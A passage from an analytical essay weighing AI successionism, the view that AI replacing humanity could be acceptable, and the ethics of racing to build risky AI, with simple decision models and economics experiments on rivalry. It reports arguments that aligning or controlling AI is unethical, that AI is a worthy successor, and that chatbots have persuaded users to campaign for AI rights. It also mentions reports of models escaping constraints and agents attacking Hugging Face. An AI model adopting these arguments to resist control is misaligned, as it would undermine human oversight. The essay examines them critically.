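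Sutton also gave reasons for welcoming succession that don't depend on its being inevitable. He described it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Until now, intelligent beings have reproduced without understanding how their own intelligence works, but they are beginning to design intelligence they understand and can improve. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. In his view, people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horrified.

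The comparison with offspring is older than today's AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Bostrom's critic Jan Kulveit, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines "mind children". Moravec regarded them as "ourselves in more potent form", so he was less alarmed than many others. But parents care how their children turn out. Patel told Sutton that people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they expected it to be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. He wanted people to give AIs good values, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary.

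Sutton's view combines a preference with a belief about the risk. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that the "light of humanity" could go on without "meat humans". This value judgement suggests that he would put s well above 0. But BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* quotes him calling concerns about AI "overblown". His optimism therefore doesn't show how high a risk of replacement he would accept if he thought the risk was real.

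Sutton also objects to controlling AI on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans shouldn't resist their rise. This argument is a reason to give AIs freedom once they exist, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create them. People who thought that safe AI would have to be enslaved could avoid the wrong by not building it.

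### A worthy successor

Other successionists would welcome replacement only by the right kind of AI. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such an AI a "worthy successor". On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks guests how people should define and create one. In a talk described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks people should consider letting AI take over the flame if it could carry it much further and have experiences better than any that humans can imagine.

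The philosopher Derek Shiller defends artificial replacement more formally. He argues that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if they can do so with little sacrifice. Artificial beings might live much better lives than humans with the same resources, so he concludes that people should let them replace humanity, provided that this requires fairly little sacrifice from those already alive. The argument supports only a gradual, peaceful handover, since an AI that killed everyone would do enormous harm to people alive at the time. It also assumes that humans and AIs couldn't share resources in a way that was nearly as good.

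Many people who want a worthy successor also think it would be wrong to align AI with human values, as most AI companies try to do, because the AI might be morally better than humans. But people have only human standards for judging whether an AI is worthy. Even if they let an AI improve on those standards, they would still need to make sure that it cared about something worth improving, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

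Humans could hand over power without dying out. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values can change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who appeared on Faggella's podcast, suggested that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Both proposals could keep humans alive, so someone who gives extinction a value of 0 could still support them.

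A few people seem willing to accept almost any successor. After Faggella's talk, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Nearly every current language model would be an acceptable successor by that standard, even if it were cruel or had no experiences.

### The symposia and the 5 to 10 per cent

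Faggella organised at least two gatherings on the subject in 2025, one of them at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his own claim, as the organiser, that the guests there included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, as well as "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans at most tasks).

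Vox reported independently on the other symposium, which met at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. It found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy. Some guests wanted to enhance humans or merge them with AI, and a biologist who favoured merging expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

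The guest list shows that some people who build and regulate AI will listen to successionists, but not how many agree with them. Faggella invited the guests, some came out of curiosity or to object, and Vox could name only the keynote speakers. Employees who attend a symposium also don't speak for their companies.

People sometimes claim that 5 to 10 per cent of those who work in AI would accept AI replacing humanity. One reader of Astral Codex Ten used the figure to explain why people should be angry, but cited no source. Surveys of AI researchers have produced similar numbers, but as estimates of how likely extinction is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome like human extinction, or 10 per cent on one version of the question. Researchers who gave those estimates may have been horrified by the prospect, so the surveys don't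 support the claim about acceptance. It is unclear whether anyone has confused the estimates with acceptance.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of written responses from researchers and found that extinction wasn't their main worry. This doesn't show that they would accept being replaced by AI, because they may just consider extinction unlikely. A useful survey would have to ask whether replacement would be acceptable if it happened, and specify whether the AI was conscious and whether people had agreed to be replaced. Without those details, someone who expects humans to merge gradually with machines could give the same answer as someone who wouldn't mind if an AI killed everyone.

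The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent might be roughly right, but there is no good evidence for it. Torres's claim that the wish for replacement is "fairly widespread" in Silicon Valley is also an impression. The view is probably much rarer among the public. In the Bryson Gillette survey, two-thirds of Americans called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

### Attachment to one's own kind

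Many people reject successionism because they are attached to humanity. They may concede that a definition of moral value covering only biological humans would be hard to justify, but nobody needs such a definition to love their own family more than strangers. Almost all parents would refuse to let someone sterilise their children to make room for cleverer, kinder and happier people, and they wouldn't feel obliged to prove that their children were objectively better.

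A successionist can reply that people don't have to endorse every preference they are born with. Many feel an urge to hurt their opponents and rightly suppress it. People can also love beings who aren't related to them, so they might come to love AIs. And humans living 10,000 years from now may have as little in common with people today as an AI would.

Some people who feel this attachment would accept very large changes if they came gradually, with each generation raising and approving of the next. They object to one group ending so that another can replace it. This objection is hard to dismiss as prejudice, because it would apply equally if the replacements were human.

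In the calculation, attachment to humanity is a low value of s. Neither successionists nor people with this attachment can show that the other side is wrong. They can't both get what they want if the AI leaves no humans alive. A world with humans and AIs might satisfy most people on both sides, including successionists who want more conscious minds but don't particularly want humans to disappear.

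The writer Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that a future deserves moral weight only if it is recognisably human. He thinks present moral ideas would stop making sense in a very different civilisation, and asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could copy itself endlessly. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently values such a world at 0.8, but less clearly a reason to value it at 0, since a strange mind could still suffer.

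### Whether anyone would be there

If AI isn't conscious and replaces humanity, there could be nobody left to experience what it achieves. Effective accelerationism raises the same worry. Anyone who thinks, as Faggella does, that consciousness is what makes the future valuable would consider this outcome as bad as an empty planet. An AI may have learned from human writing to talk convincingly about its feelings, so what it says is weak evidence that it is conscious.

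Matthew Barnett writes in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that future AIs are quite likely to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He argues that people shouldn't discount those interests just because the AIs are made of silicon or were trained rather than evolved, and that anyone who wants to treat AIs as property should give a specific ethical reason.

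Even if Barnett is right, equal standing wouldn't justify replacement. Someone who accepts that a neighbour matters as much as they do has no duty to give the neighbour their house. To justify replacing humans, AIs would have to matter more, or there would have to be so many of them that their interests outweighed everyone else's. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider whether the combined interests of AIs might outweigh those of humans if consciousness is central to moral standing and AIs become conscious. *Superhuman Moral Standing* notes that most philosophers think no being can matter more than a human, then explores how one might.

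These arguments would also apply to beings other than AI. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if insects are conscious, there are enough of them for their combined interests to outweigh human ones. Someone who finds it absurd to give up human interests for insects needs to explain why numbers should decide the matter for AIs. They could say that AIs might have much richer experiences than insects, but nobody yet knows whether AIs have experiences at all.

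### Consent and mistakes that nobody could correct

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to end humanity on behalf of everyone who might come later. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar objection in Jacobin, accusing Page and Sutton of "playing dice with humanity's future" and saying he personally thought this should be a crime.

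Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which seems to answer this objection but is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable. If most people refuse, either succession won't happen or someone will impose it on them. A voluntary succession would probably be slow. Some people might choose to raise artificial children or gradually replace parts of their own brains while others carried on as before, and humanity would survive as long as some families wanted human descendants.

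Kulveit also warns that people understand consciousness and value too poorly to know what replacement would destroy. They can correct most mistakes, but nobody would be left to correct the choice of a wrong successor. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that any decision about a successor should wait until they do. A successionist who agreed that the choice was permanent could accept this advice without changing their goal.

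By then, AIs might be very good at arguing their own case. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to become emotionally attached to them and to campaign for AI rights. A more capable system could convince people that it was a worthy successor even if it wasn't. If people had relied on AIs for advice, even a worldwide vote in its favour would be poor evidence that it was worthy.

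### Why the idea spreads

Most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about why people might adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. Kulveit argues that AI progress puts people under mental strain and that they welcome ideas that relieve it. Someone who builds advanced AI may know that it could kill everyone and still want to feel like a good person. Expecting machines to make human work and talent pointless is sad, and thinking about extinction is frightening. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from long experience that technology makes life better. Successionism eases all these tensions by presenting the builder as a hero and the end of humanity as progress.

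He thinks successionism draws on ideas many people already hold. Some are bitter about what humans have done to each other and to nature. Others admire the campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, and see prejudice against AI as the next wrong to put right. Chatbots may add to its appeal, since some talk to users about AI consciousness or a partnership between humans and machines.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no test of it. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build AI than among similar people in other fields, and most common among builders who take the danger seriously. Nobody has the survey data to check this. Kulveit himself says successionism is an unusual way of easing the strain. More people tell themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

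One reader complained that Kulveit was psychoanalysing his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI. Kulveit accepted that he could have used several ideologies as examples, and said he had similar concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI. His account gives people who find successionism comforting a reason to recheck their arguments, but it can't show that those arguments are wrong. He gives his objections to them separately.

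### Whether successionists should hurry

Ordinary safety research is less attractive to people who value a successor. Suppose such research could halve the 20 per cent chance of replacement in the earlier example. That would be worth 0.1 × 1.1, or 0.11, to the person who sees no value in a successor, but only 0.1 × (1.1 − 0.8), or 0.03, to someone certain that the successor would be worthy. The second person would therefore give up much less wealth or time for the research.

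However, a successionist who doubts that AI would be a worthy successor has a reason to be careful that other people lack. If the chance of a worthy successor is 50 per cent, research that raised it to 75 per cent would be worth 0.04 to them, even if the research did nothing to prevent replacement. Such a successionist might want years of work on whether AIs are conscious and what AIs care about. Bentham's Bulldog likewise wants AIs to be aligned and well tested before they take over important decisions.

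Such research could justify a long delay. As with Verdon's energy goal, waiting 50 years would sacrifice very little if the resulting civilisation lasted for millions of years, so even a tiny increase in the chance of a worthy successor would make the wait worthwhile. Someone who would accept any successor has no such reason to wait, and might see each year of human control as wasted.

In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton urges people to welcome AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", but that doesn't commit him to the fastest possible development. He also opposes centralised control based on fear. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and AIs pursue their own goals without a common purpose. Developers could cooperate this way at any speed, but without some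 common rule it would be hard to stop one of them from rushing ahead with an unworthy successor.

Even a careful successionist may hurry if a rival is about to build an AI that would replace humanity and experience nothing, because waiting to perfect a better one may achieve little. Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make a similar case for speed in a sentence that Kulveit quotes. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence", though the sentence doesn't mention extinction.

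## Winning as a duty: those who hold that the right side must be first

Many people who want humanity to survive also argue that others will build advanced AI if they don't. The argument is most persuasive if someone will soon build superintelligence regardless, and the leading rival is either a dictatorship that would use it to rule forever or a company too careless to control it. In that case, staying out of the race leaves the danger in place and gives the worst competitor a better chance of winning. A government or company that could do better would seem to have a duty to get there first, even at a large risk.

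### How much risk a bad rival justifies

Take actor A again, who values success (G) at 1.05 and, with no rival, refuses any risk above 4.8 per cent. Now a rival is certain to build the system if A doesn't. The rival's catastrophe probability is q, and A values the rival's safe success at R. Leaving the system to the rival is worth (1 − q)R to A. If A can win by going ahead at a catastrophe probability of p, that is worth (1 − p)G. A should therefore go ahead when

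p < 1 − (1 − q)R / G

Here are the results when the rival's own risk is 10 per cent:

| Value of the rival's safe success (R) | Value of leaving it to the rival | Highest risk A would take to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 (as good as A's own) | 0.945 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 83% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0 | Anything short of certain extinction |

A wants the benefits of AI just as much in every row, and only A's opinion of the rival changes. In formal models of AI races, this opinion is called enmity, meaning how bad an actor thinks a rival's safe victory would be.

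Fear of a careless rival justifies taking much less risk than fear of a tyrannical one. If A thinks the rival would use the system as well as A would, but would run a 40 per cent risk in building it, A may run a risk of up to 40 per cent. If A instead fears tyranny, A may take far more risk than the rival and still think it right to win.

An R of 0.2 is extreme. It means that A would be indifferent between living under the rival and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of a world without the new AI. The table also assumes that A is certain to win if it tries. If A has only an even chance of winning, the highest acceptable risk at an R of 0.2 falls from 83 to 71 per cent.

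### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Donald Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to slow down mainly to the contest with China. His administration's AI Action Plan also aims to spread American AI abroad.

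Trump's statements are a poor example of knowingly accepting a large risk to win, because he also said that the critics were warning of "things that won't happen". An official who believed the warnings could still use his argument, but would have to say how much danger was worth accepting to beat China.

Chinese official writing puts less emphasis on winning. On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan grants that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival during an intelligence explosion, in which it rapidly improves itself. The essay argues that no country can handle such risks alone.

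The essay doesn't propose slowing down, though. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits and lasting human control over AI, but also room for industry to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan suggests they cooperate first on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan admits that cooperation has stalled in some areas, including joint assessment of AI risks, which would bear directly on human survival.

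Qing Yuan blames the stalemate on "certain countries" that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs, and ends by urging readers to stand on the right side of history. The essay never says China must be first, but China has had that ambition for years. In 2017, Musk emailed his colleagues at OpenAI a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

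An essay that blames American export controls for the lack of cooperation serves China's interests, so it is limited evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. If they take those dangers seriously, China is also developing advanced AI that its policymakers believe could be catastrophic.

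### Safety-minded companies at the frontier

Of the AI companies that warn of catastrophe, Anthropic makes the most detailed case for an American victory, in *2028* (2026). Its central fear is automated repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse, but powerful AI could do the work instead. Anthropic therefore considers a lead for the Chinese Communist Party one of the greatest threats to a good outcome, citing surveillance in Xinjiang and China's export of surveillance technology to other autocrats.

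Anthropic also argues that a large American lead would make AI safer, because when two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects the talks to go best when the United States is far ahead.

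Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be first. If it were level with China, he said, it would have to worry about both an unsafe Chinese system and Chinese domination. He favors export controls because they extend the lead by slowing the rival, so the leader doesn't have to hurry.

The evidence that Chinese developers are more careless is mixed. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test is good evidence about misuse, but weak evidence about which country would keep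 control of a much more capable system. The attack on Hugging Face, which helped persuade Amodei that AI development should slow down, came from agents made by OpenAI, an American company. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies to sell AI, so the policies it recommends would help its business.

### OpenAI's founding correspondence

OpenAI began with the same argument, but feared that Google would win. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects, in order, many of the founders' emails that Musk's lawsuit made public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.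 A month later, he suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern it and decide what was good for the world when that was unclear.

Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. In February 2016, he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of building human-like AI within two or three years would probably pass 10 per cent, though it might not pass 50. He added that it was far better to overestimate a competitor than to underestimate one. Three days later, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes another document from the lawsuit, whose writer saw little chance of a good future unless someone slowed down Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind.

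These fears made the competition more intense. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In the same email as his remark about one mind ruling the world, Musk told Greg Brockman, who was hiring for OpenAI, to do whatever it took to attract the best people. Yet in *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founders offer little evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule the world. One reader of the emails found the fear strange because Hassabis's values seemed ordinary and humanist, which might have made a clear DeepMind lead one of the better outcomes.

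### Winning as a means and as an end

Most of these arguments treat winning as a means of preventing tyranny or disaster. Someone who holds this view should become more cautious if the rival becomes less of a threat. Suppose A rates the rival's victory at 0.2 and would accept an 83 per cent risk to prevent it. If A learns that the rival would use AI as well as A would, A's limit falls to 10 per cent. If the rival stops racing, the limit falls to 4.8 per cent. But a person may also have a moral commitment to being first, perhaps because they think their nation has a mission or that only their values deserve to shape the future, and neither piece of news would make them give up that commitment.

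It's hard to tell from what people say about their rivals whether they see winning as a duty or want it for its own sake, because those who want it for its own sake can usually find faults in the other side too. Their behaviour is more informative when the rival changes, or when winning would no longer serve the purpose they gave for it.

OpenAI's founders faced such a case in September 2017, when they were negotiating over a new for-profit company and Musk wanted initial control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and concluded that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk replied within minutes that he had "had enough". If Brockman and Sutskever had wanted only to beat DeepMind, they could have accepted his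 terms, since they thought joining forces with him gave them the best chance of success.

In January 2018, Brockman put the instrumental view more plainly in another email released by OpenAI: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted the company to tell people that it was "better red than dead", reversing a Cold War slogan, and that it wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. Compton had expressed the same preference about Nazi rule. But a developer could hold this preference and still accept a great deal of risk. The preference only means that R is above zero, and at an R of 0.2 the acceptable risk is as high as 83 per cent.

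OpenAI's charter, published three months later, turned the idea into a promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. An instrumental view requires this, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so it could always find a reason to refuse if it wanted to win.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. This could reflect a wish to be in charge or a belief that nobody else could be trusted to prevent a dictatorship. His lawsuit didn't settle the matter, because the jury found that he had filed it too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI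 industry lost* (2026) concludes that power struggles soon consumed the people who had set out to stop a single company from monopolising AI.

Amodei's position has changed with his beliefs about the danger, which suggests that he treats winning as a means. Early in 2026, he insisted on pushing ahead, as Häggström complained. In September, he still argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he now wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, whatever other companies did. Any limits on speed would depend on coordination, first among companies in democracies and then, if possible, with authoritarian governments.

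*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed at the end of November that it had delayed training. A company determined to be first no matter what would be less likely to delay. But according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was already winning the commercial race, and a leader can delay somewhat without losing its place. A pause that let a competitor move ahead would be a stronger test.

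Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington that September, which gave him a clearer opportunity to show which view he held. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But on 26 September, Trump said he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Days later, he announced a voluntary safety accord with six American companies but still rejected joint work with China (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

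Someone who wanted to win only to stop China from winning should find it easier to slow down when far ahead. Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to cooperate, which suggests that he values the lead itself. But he also thinks the danger is exaggerated, so he may just see little to gain from slowing down, or he may have understood cooperation to mean sharing American technology.

China's calls for cooperation don't show how it would behave if it were in the lead. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. But a country that is behind gains from any rule that restrains the country ahead, whether or not it wants to be first. China would give better evidence of its intentions by offering to let inspectors verify a limit on its own most advanced systems.

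### When both sides feel the same duty

Each side can use this argument against the other. Suppose two developers both have A's values, and each rates the other's victory at 0.2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but their haste raises the risk of catastrophe to 60 per cent. Racing is worth 0.25 to each, and staying out while the other races is worth 0.18, so both race. If they had trusted each other enough to hold back, the outcome would have been worth 1 to each.

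Supporters can reply that the two sides aren't equally right. A world run by a surveillance state might be much worse than one led by democracies, whatever that state's leaders think. That may justify wanting the democracies to win. But if Chinese leaders believe American domination would be intolerable, they'll take risks to prevent it, and those risks will be just as large if they're wrong.

This also makes it dangerous to seek a very large lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Anthropic expects such an advantage to give democracies better terms in negotiations. A rival that expected to lose everything might negotiate, but it might also cut corners on safety or attack the leader's data centres while it still could.

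Bauschard also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model isn't enough to give a country military control of the world, which also depends on things like factories, energy and allies. An authoritarian government can treat its own people terribly without planning to rule other countries. More than a billion people already live under the Chinese Communist Party, and presumably few of them would prefer an 80 per cent chance of extinction. Anthropic's best answer is that AI could make repression permanent and far more thorough, so life in China today is a poor guide to how bad a Chinese victory would be. If so, the value of R depends heavily on a prediction about how AI would change dictatorship, as well as on how much someone values freedom.

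### Whether the winner would be in control

The right side gains nothing by finishing first if it loses control of what it built. Bauschard points out that an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength might also be too powerful for the United States to control. The formula includes this danger in p, so citing the horrors of a rival's victory without estimating p leaves the argument incomplete.

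Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that p, the chance of disaster, depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a good reason to prefer a careful winner, if the winner has time to be careful. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months". The six months of safety work in Amodei's example could use up all of that lead.

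Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that even a year or two wouldn't be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei seems to expect that democracies could do it largely by themselves. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and someone could side with either of them without changing their opinion of the Chinese government.

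Even a winner that kept control might not remain the right side. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because the companies control data centres and models and can influence millions of users. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think the head of the leading company should set the pace for everyone. Outside evaluators would help if someone had the power to act on what they found.

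### Whether others would stop

Altman decided that AI was almost certainly unstoppable before anyone had seriously tried to stop it. Google had no equal at the time, so he and Musk helped create a race by founding a competitor, and that race later made AI harder to stop. They may still have been right that AI was coming, but their actions can't count as evidence for it.

A doesn't need to be certain that the rival will build the system to justify going ahead, but the more dangerous the system is, the stronger the evidence about the rival has to be. With an R of 0.2, A would accept a 10 per cent risk if the chance of the rival building the system were at least about 7 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, that chance would have to be at least 58 per cent.

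A government can also look for that evidence before it commits to racing. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, it would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. The plan still treats a Chinese victory as bad, but it does not assume that China intends to race.

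Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A pause would use up some of the American lead, and China might agree to one and cheat. Bauschard, though critical of Amodei's case, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. These objections are strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short pause during negotiations, because a country several months ahead could end the pause before losing its lead.

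Chinese officials can ask the same question about the United States. Trump has said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", so they have good reason to think the Americans won't stop.

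## Prestige, rivalry and the wish to be ahead of others

A government that wants to win only because it fears domination by a rival should worry less about losing if the rival turns out to be harmless. Other actors want to be ahead for its own sake, or for the admiration it brings, and even a harmless rival's success bothers them. They may turn down an agreement that would benefit everyone if the rival would gain more than they would.

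### Why a leader might refuse a slowdown that helps it

Concern for rank can be represented by subtracting part of the rival's gain from one's own:

utility = own gain − r × rival's gain

An actor with an r of 0 doesn't care how the rival does, and one with a negative r wants the rival to do well. If both actors have an r of 1, whatever pleases one displeases the other equally, so no agreement can please both.

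Suppose a leading developer and a follower are considering a joint slowdown. Each values being first at 100, coming second at 80 and extinction at 0. They agree that slowing down would halve the probability of catastrophe, but it would also let the follower catch up somewhat. Both have an r of 0.25.

| | Both race | Both slow down | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability | 10% | 5% | |
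| Leader's chance of winning, if no catastrophe | 80% | 60% | |
| Leader's expected gain | 86.4 | 87.4 | +1.0 |
| Follower's expected gain | 75.6 | 83.6 | +8.0 |
| Leader's utility | 67.5 | 66.5 | −1.0 |
| Follower's utility | 54.0 | 61.8 | +7.8 |

A leader who ignored the follower would accept the slowdown, which is worth one point to it. But this leader subtracts two points, a quarter of the follower's eight, so it ends up one point worse off and refuses. It would refuse at any r above one-eighth, even though the two developers agree about the danger and neither expects the other to misuse AI.

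Concern for rank (r) raises the value the leader places on winning from 0.25 to 0.45. If r were above 0.8, the leader would rather everyone die than come second.

The agreement could still work on better terms. If the slowdown kept the leader's chance of winning at 80 per cent, the leader would gain 4.8 points and the follower 4.2, and both would accept even with an r as high as 0.8.

### Surveys on relative income

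In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published *Is More Always Better?*, a survey of 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. In the formula, that choice requires an r above roughly 0.29.

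Later surveys found similar attitudes. Alpizar and colleagues estimated that about 45 per cent of the value of extra income came from being better off than others, which is equivalent to an r of 0.45 if people compare themselves with the average. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes this study and a Swedish one in which people cared a lot about their rank in income and cars, but less about their rank in leisure and car safety.

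That difference can affect whether a leader accepts a slowdown. Of the follower's eight-point gain in the example, 4.2 points come from the lower risk of catastrophe and 3.8 from better odds of winning. A leader who objected only to the follower's better odds would accept the slowdown at an r of 0.25, but by a narrow margin.

Hypothetical choices may exaggerate how much people care about rank. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes the survey evidence and argues that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. Respondents may also have doubted that a house would cost the same if everyone else were twice as rich as they were.

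### Paying to win in the laboratory

Economists have also studied rivalry with real money. In a standard contest experiment, each player bids for a prize, and their chance of winning is their share of all the bids, as if each dollar bought a lottery ticket. Everyone pays their bid, whether they win or lose. With two players and a prize of v, someone who bids b against a rival's bid of a can expect to earn

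v × b / (a + b) − b

Each extra dollar raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player bids a quarter of the prize, or $2 for a prize of $8.

Most people in contest experiments bid more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found statistically significant overbidding in 28. In the median study, bids were 72 per cent above the equilibrium, and in several studies the players lost money on average.

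One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, tested this with 84 students at Purdue University. The students first bid over many rounds for a prize of 120 tokens, worth $2. Sheremeta then asked them to bid for a prize worth nothing, though they would have to pay their bids and would learn only whether they had won. More than 40 per cent bid something, and those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more for the real one (a correlation of 0.31).

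When the prize was worth nothing, students bid only about 20 cents on average. But a player's best bid is well below what winning is worth to them, so Sheremeta inferred that winning itself was worth about $1, half as much as the real prize. In the four-player contest, players who cared only about money would bid an average of 22.5 tokens. Adding the value of winning to the prize raises that prediction to 34.3, and the students actually bid 34.1. The same method was less accurate for the first stage of a two-stage contest, where it predicted 27.1 tokens and the students bid 18.9.

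Several teams have repeated the zero-prize test with similar results. In one experiment described in Sheremeta's survey, 51 per cent of participants put a positive value on winning, and 67 per cent behaved as if they wanted to earn more than the others. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) uses a different method and also estimates the value of winning at about half the money prize. It cautions against explaining every difference between players by assuming that some enjoy winning more.

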